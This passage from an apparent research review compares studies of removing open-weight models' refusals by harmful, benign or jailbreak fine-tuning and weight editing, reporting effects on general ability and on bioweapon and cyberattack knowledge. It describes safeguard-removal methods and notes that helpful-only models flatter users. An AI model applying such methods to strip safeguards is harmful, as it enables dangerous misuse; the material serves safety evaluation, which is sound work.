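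Editing also seems to reduce the ability of reasoning models more than that of ordinary models. In Halloran's results, reasoning models lost 4.0% of their ability on average, compared with 0.3% for ordinary models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B did especially badly, losing 5.4% and still refusing 70.6% of harmful requests.

### Book text, training intensity or jailbreak content

About 98% of Halloran's training examples were harmless book text, and the other 2% were harmful examples with jailbreak content. Halloran trained no copies on the book text alone or on the book text mixed with plain harmful examples. The loss could therefore come from the book text, from training too intensively, from the jailbreak content, or from some combination of these.

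Harmless data can cause losses this large. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, with no jailbreak involved, lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Instruction-following was among the abilities that declined.

How much of its earlier ability a model loses in fine-tuning depends heavily on the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned models on harmless tasks such as answering science questions and using software tools. In one comparison, two settings differed by only about one percentage point in skill at the new task, but the gentler setting preserved about nine points more of the model's earlier abilities. Most of the experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the same general pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and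 Qwen2.5-14B, which are closely related to models in Halloran's study.

Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage was in tests where the model writes its own answer, including IFEval, programming and mathematics, while scores on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. Halloran's models also lost far more on IFEval than on MMLU. This shows that a model can lose ability in this pattern without any harmful or jailbreak content in its training data, though it doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

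This may not apply to Halloran's models, for two reasons. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for low-rank methods such as LoRA, and Halloran used a version of LoRA. Gentler training also doesn't always do less damage. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 64.2 to 40.5 on IFEval with a gentler setting, but only to 54.3 with a stronger one.

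Halloran's paper contains a partial control. To try to make the edited models safer, Halloran fine-tuned them on 243,000 harmless instructions and answers, using a gentler setting. That is almost fifty times as many examples as in the jailbreak-tuning data, yet the models' general ability did not fall drastically. Their refusals partly came back, so benign fine-tuning doesn't always erode refusals. The number of harmless examples alone therefore seems unlikely to be the problem. But this experiment changed both the kind of text and the intensity of training, so we can't tell which mattered.

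The best evidence on the jailbreak content comes from MMLU tests by Murphy and colleagues, in which jailbreak-tuning preserved accuracy at least as well as plain harmful fine-tuning. The jailbreak content is therefore the least likely of the three to be the main cause, at least when it doesn't require ciphers or rare languages, although MMLU may not detect damage to a model's writing.

### Why other studies found smaller losses

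Most of the OpenAI models kept their MMLU scores after training on a mixture much like Halloran's, so the mixture doesn't always damage a model. The OpenAI models are probably much larger than Halloran's, and Murphy and colleagues used fewer passes through the data in their main experiments. Either difference could have protected the models' scores.

Model size explains little of the variation in how much ability Halloran's models lost from jailbreak-tuning. The four-billion-parameter models lost the least, but the 14-billion-parameter models lost about as much as the eight-billion-parameter ones. However, these models come from different families, and all are probably much smaller than GPT-4o.

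The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. If GPT-4o had lost eight points on MMLU, as Halloran's models did on average, a 570-question test would probably have shown it. But a thirty-point loss on IFEval would have gone unnoticed if the MMLU score had barely changed.

TamperBench differs more, because Hossain and colleagues left the book text out of jailbreak-tuning and searched for settings that worked on each model. Their very harmful runs within the 10% limit show that training on jailbreak content can cause only a small loss on MMLU-Pro if the attacker chooses the settings well.

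TamperBench also shows that intensive training can badly damage a model without any jailbreak content. The version of Qwen3-8B that lost most of its MMLU-Pro accuracy had plain harmful fine-tuning, with no book text or jailbreak phrase. The model that copied worked examples after fine-tuning on mostly everyday instructions scored 3% even with no examples in the prompt, so copying can't fully explain its loss.

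The runs within TamperBench's limit may still have lost some of the abilities that Halloran measured. Halloran's jailbreak-tuned Qwen3-4B lost 6.8% of its MMLU accuracy, which would satisfy a 10% limit on that test, but it lost 37% of its IFEval score. MMLU-Pro is probably a better filter than MMLU, because the model has to write out an answer that a program can read. But Hossain and colleagues report agreement between MMLU-Pro and other tests only for models that lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro, so their result doesn't show how often models that passed had also kept their ability to follow instructions.

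These results make it likely that intensive training caused much of Halloran's loss and that the book text influenced which abilities suffered. A model trained hard to continue stories would likely get worse at following instructions and summarising before it forgot many facts. This is an inference from studies that used different models, data and tests.

### The missing control

To settle the question, someone would have to train several copies of the same model at the same intensity and change one ingredient at a time. One copy would get only the book text, a second would get the book text with plain harmful examples, and a third would get the same mixture with the jailbreak content added. If L is the ability that each copy loses, then

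effect of the book text and the training itself = L(book text),

effect of the harmful examples = L(book text + harmful) − L(book text),

effect of the jailbreak content = L(book text + harmful + jailbreak) − L(book text + harmful).

If the copy trained only on book text lost about as much as Halloran's models did, the jailbreak content would not be the cause. If only the last copy showed the loss, Halloran's interpretation would be right.

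Two more experiments would separate the effect of the book text from the effect of training intensity. One would replace the book text with ordinary instructions and answers to test whether the kind of harmless text matters. The other would repeat everything at several intensities to test whether gentler training can remove as many refusals with less damage to the model. The copies compared should also refuse at the same low rate.

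The tests should include written answers as well as multiple choice, and researchers should run them with and without the jailbreak phrase. A jailbreak-tuned model may have learned to continue text when the phrase is absent and give detailed answers when it is present.

IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A single run of each copy would be enough to find the source of a thirty-point loss, but detecting a difference of a few points would require repeated runs.

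Murphy and colleagues have already done much of the training. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on all three mixtures at a range of intensities, and at least one of their combinations for the Llama model closely resembles Halloran's. They scored these copies only for harmfulness, so testing the same copies for competence would supply most of the missing evidence.

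## Tests of dangerous knowledge after harmful fine-tuning

A model could follow instructions and summarise meetings well without knowing anything useful about weapons, so researchers have to test its knowledge of dangerous subjects directly. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues ran such tests on eleven open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. A month later, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published similar tests of gpt-oss-120b.

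### Separate tests of willingness and knowledge

The Safety Gap Toolkit is software for removing an open-weight model's safeguards and testing the model before and after. To measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, Dombrowski and colleagues used a language model to write 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. They used the StrongREJECT evaluator to classify whether each answer complied.

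The test of knowledge is WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on the same three subjects. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit can get an answer even from a model that would refuse, because it takes whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model rates most probable as the first token of its reply. As a rough check on writing, Claude 3.5 Haiku also rates the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

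The estimate of danger is the compliance rate multiplied by WMDP accuracy, and the safety gap is the change in it:

safety gap = (compliance × accuracy) after removal − (compliance × accuracy) before.

An ignorant model doesn't score zero on this scale, because one that complied with everything and guessed every answer would still get about 0.25.

### The effect of model size

The table gives the estimates for biology, calculated from the reported compliance and accuracy. The benign column is for the larger of two harmless datasets.

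| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
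| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. In the Llama family, the estimate after harmful fine-tuning doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy rises from 57% to 85% and compliance from 58% to 80%, so knowledge and willingness to answer contribute about equally to the increase.

The Qwen gap widens for a different reason. It grows from 0.03 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.62 at 32 billion, and more than half of that growth occurs because the larger original model refuses far more often. A wide gap can therefore mean that the original model refuses effectively. The score after fine-tuning better indicates what an attacker could get, and for Qwen it stops rising at 32 billion parameters.

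Larger models also kept more of their writing quality. After harmful fine-tuning, the rating for trivia answers fell from 80% to 58% for the smallest Llama model but only from 97% to 92% for the largest, which needed a slightly different training setup. This is some reason to expect smaller losses in very large models than Halloran found in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Harmful and benign data side by side

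The toolkit includes benign fine-tuning, so its results allow a direct comparison on dangerous subjects between attacked models and models whose safety was eroded by benign fine-tuning. The next table shows averages across all eleven models, including Llama-3.1-70B.

| Version | Complies with biology requests | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | Trivia quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 73% | 50% | 90% |
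| Harmful fine-tuning | 78% | 73% | 49% | 77% |
| Benign, 50 examples | 72% | 73% | 49% | 79% |
| Benign, 1,000 examples | 73% | 73% | 48% | 79% |

On these measures, the models whose safeguards had eroded under benign fine-tuning were about as competent as the attacked ones. They were also nearly as willing to answer, which is surprising given the large gap in TamperBench. But Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings for each attack, and their benign data came from books.

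The toolkit's benign data come from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, filtered to keep only safe answers, so many of the examples show a model refusing. After training on these data, Llama-3.1-8B went from complying with almost no biology requests to complying with 86%, although one would expect the examples to reinforce refusals. Some of the training answers are safe replies that aren't refusals, and the evaluator may have counted a few similar replies as compliance. A business's own data would seldom contain examples like the toolkit's, so its model might behave differently.

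The averages also don't show that two large models lost knowledge. After fine-tuning on 1,000 benign examples, cybersecurity accuracy fell from 63% to 54% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 61% to 53% for Qwen2.5-32B. After harmful fine-tuning, they scored 62% and 60%. The most likely cause of the drop is the amount of training, since the harmful dataset was much smaller and the same models scored 61% and 59% after only 50 benign examples.

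Weight orthogonalization worked better than either kind of fine-tuning. The nine models that Dombrowski and colleagues managed to edit complied with 93% of biology requests on average, and their trivia quality fell from 92% to 91%.

None of the toolkit's tests checks whether an answer to a dangerous request is correct. The fall in trivia quality suggests that both harmful and benign fine-tuning do some damage that the multiple-choice scores don't reflect.

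### Removing refusals and adding skill

OpenAI's study distinguishes two kinds of training an attacker might give a model. Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests, and is meant to make it comply without making it more capable. Training in a particular field is meant to make it more capable as well. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it extra practice on questions in the field. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

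Four tests cover biology. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Another requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the last two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long written answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
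|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

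Anti-refusal training raised the score for long written answers from zero to 62.5%. This was nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement on this test, and the model already had the knowledge. Scores barely changed on the other three tests, whose questions the original model seldom or never refused. The largest change, a four-point fall on ProtocolQA, is well within the margin of error for 108 questions. So a model can lose its refusals without clearly losing competence on dangerous subjects, at least when a well-equipped company does the training.

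The added skill helped much less. Browsing raised the tacit knowledge score by about eight points, and the biology training then added almost nothing. On long written answers, browsing and biology training each added between four and five points. Even with practice material aimed at finding mistakes in procedures, the model scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, while the median human expert scored 42%.

Wallace and colleagues treated the three rival open-weight models differently from gpt-oss. They didn't fine-tune these models or let them browse. When a model refused to give long written answers, they used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get them. Jailbreak prompts can reduce accuracy, so these scores may be too low, yet DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 scored higher than the fully trained gpt-oss on the long-answer test. The researchers acknowledge that they underestimate what an attacker could do with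 the rival models. This supports their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological capability already available in open models.

OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold, was clearly better than gpt-oss at finding mistakes in procedures. The two scored about the same on tacit knowledge: gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper's text, but o3 is slightly ahead in the paper's chart and in OpenAI's model card.

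Removing refusals also let Wallace and colleagues check whether an earlier safeguard had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's pretraining data. The researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, and the two models did about equally well on biology. If the models had still refused, the researchers could not have compared their knowledge on the most sensitive questions.

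### Little gain in cybersecurity

The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so anti-refusal training could not raise its scores. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. The trained model scored three points below o3.

In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. The paper reports some successes with hints, but the model card reports none. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found by browsing contributed to progress in only 4%.

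These results show what extra training could do for an open model in August 2025. A newer model that is better at long tasks would not have the same weaknesses, so gpt-oss's small gain is a poor guide to how much a current model would gain.

### Tests from 2026

A more recent independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, found that fine-tuning cut refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. The fine-tuned model "appears to have retained nearly all of its capabilities", according to a passage quoted in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* The evaluation also found that Kimi K2.5's ability in dangerous fields was close to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the pattern OpenAI found seems to hold for much more capable models.

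Other evaluators switch safeguards off instead of training them away. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, disabled the system-level safeguards on American closed models before comparing their hacking ability with Kimi K3's. This shows more of what the closed models can do, but doesn't test the effects of fine-tuning. Some models comply without either change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

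Evaluators have also become more careful about how they measure refusals. For one biology test, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the refusal rate separately from accuracy on the remaining answers. It counts only explicit statements of unwillingness as refusals. A failed attempt therefore lowers accuracy, whereas StrongREJECT may count it as a refusal.

Even accuracy calculated only on the questions a model answers can mislead. On a molecular biology test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a pre-release OpenAI model answered every question and scored 56.2%. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test, and the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest.

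Helpful-only models may not be ideal test subjects either. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that many of them flatter the user, behave inconsistently or show other signs of misalignment, and that anti-refusal training reproduced many of these problems. A model that flatters its user might agree with a mistaken plan even when it could have identified the mistake. This would make the model less useful to an attacker, but it wouldn't show up in a multiple-choice score.

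None of the tests of dangerous knowledge described here compares real competence across all three kinds of fine-tuning. None includes a jailbreak-tuned model. OpenAI's study also lacks a model whose safeguards were eroded by benign fine-tuning, and the toolkit's benign data are far from typical. TamperBench covers all three kinds but measures competence with a general exam. As future work, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks to the toolkit's fine-tuning data, which would supply part of the missing comparison.

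### Why such tests are hard to publish

The most direct test would use realistic dangerous requests and compare each answer with one written by an expert. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and point out that publishing one could be a security risk because the correct answers would be dangerous instructions. They released their 1,111 requests without answers. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and did not release the fine-tuned models.

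Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on the questions. To avoid this, OpenAI had scientists write the TroubleshootingBench questions from laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online.

Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Before gpt-oss was released, METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish its account. METR asked OpenAI to report which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for the model with only its refusals removed. METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3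 on most tests, but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

Many developers may not run such tests. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release.

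### From benchmark scores to real harm

A high score on a dangerous subject doesn't mean that a model could help someone cause harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult, and scores vary widely by step. The fully trained gpt-oss scored 71.5% on long written answers, where OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts is 20%, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Someone relying on the model could get a fluent plan but be unable to work out why an experiment had failed.

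How much a model's failures hinder an attacker also depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could tolerate that many failures, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

A model's danger also depends on what people could do without it. OpenAI gave a lot of weight to how little gpt-oss added to what existing open models could do, but Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone. A series of releases that each add very little could together reach a dangerous level.

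Trials with people come closer to measuring real help. Of the seven AI companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one. It gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, which is enough to detect a large difference between the groups. Comparing models fine-tuned in three ways would probably take many more participants, since the differences between them are likely to be smaller.
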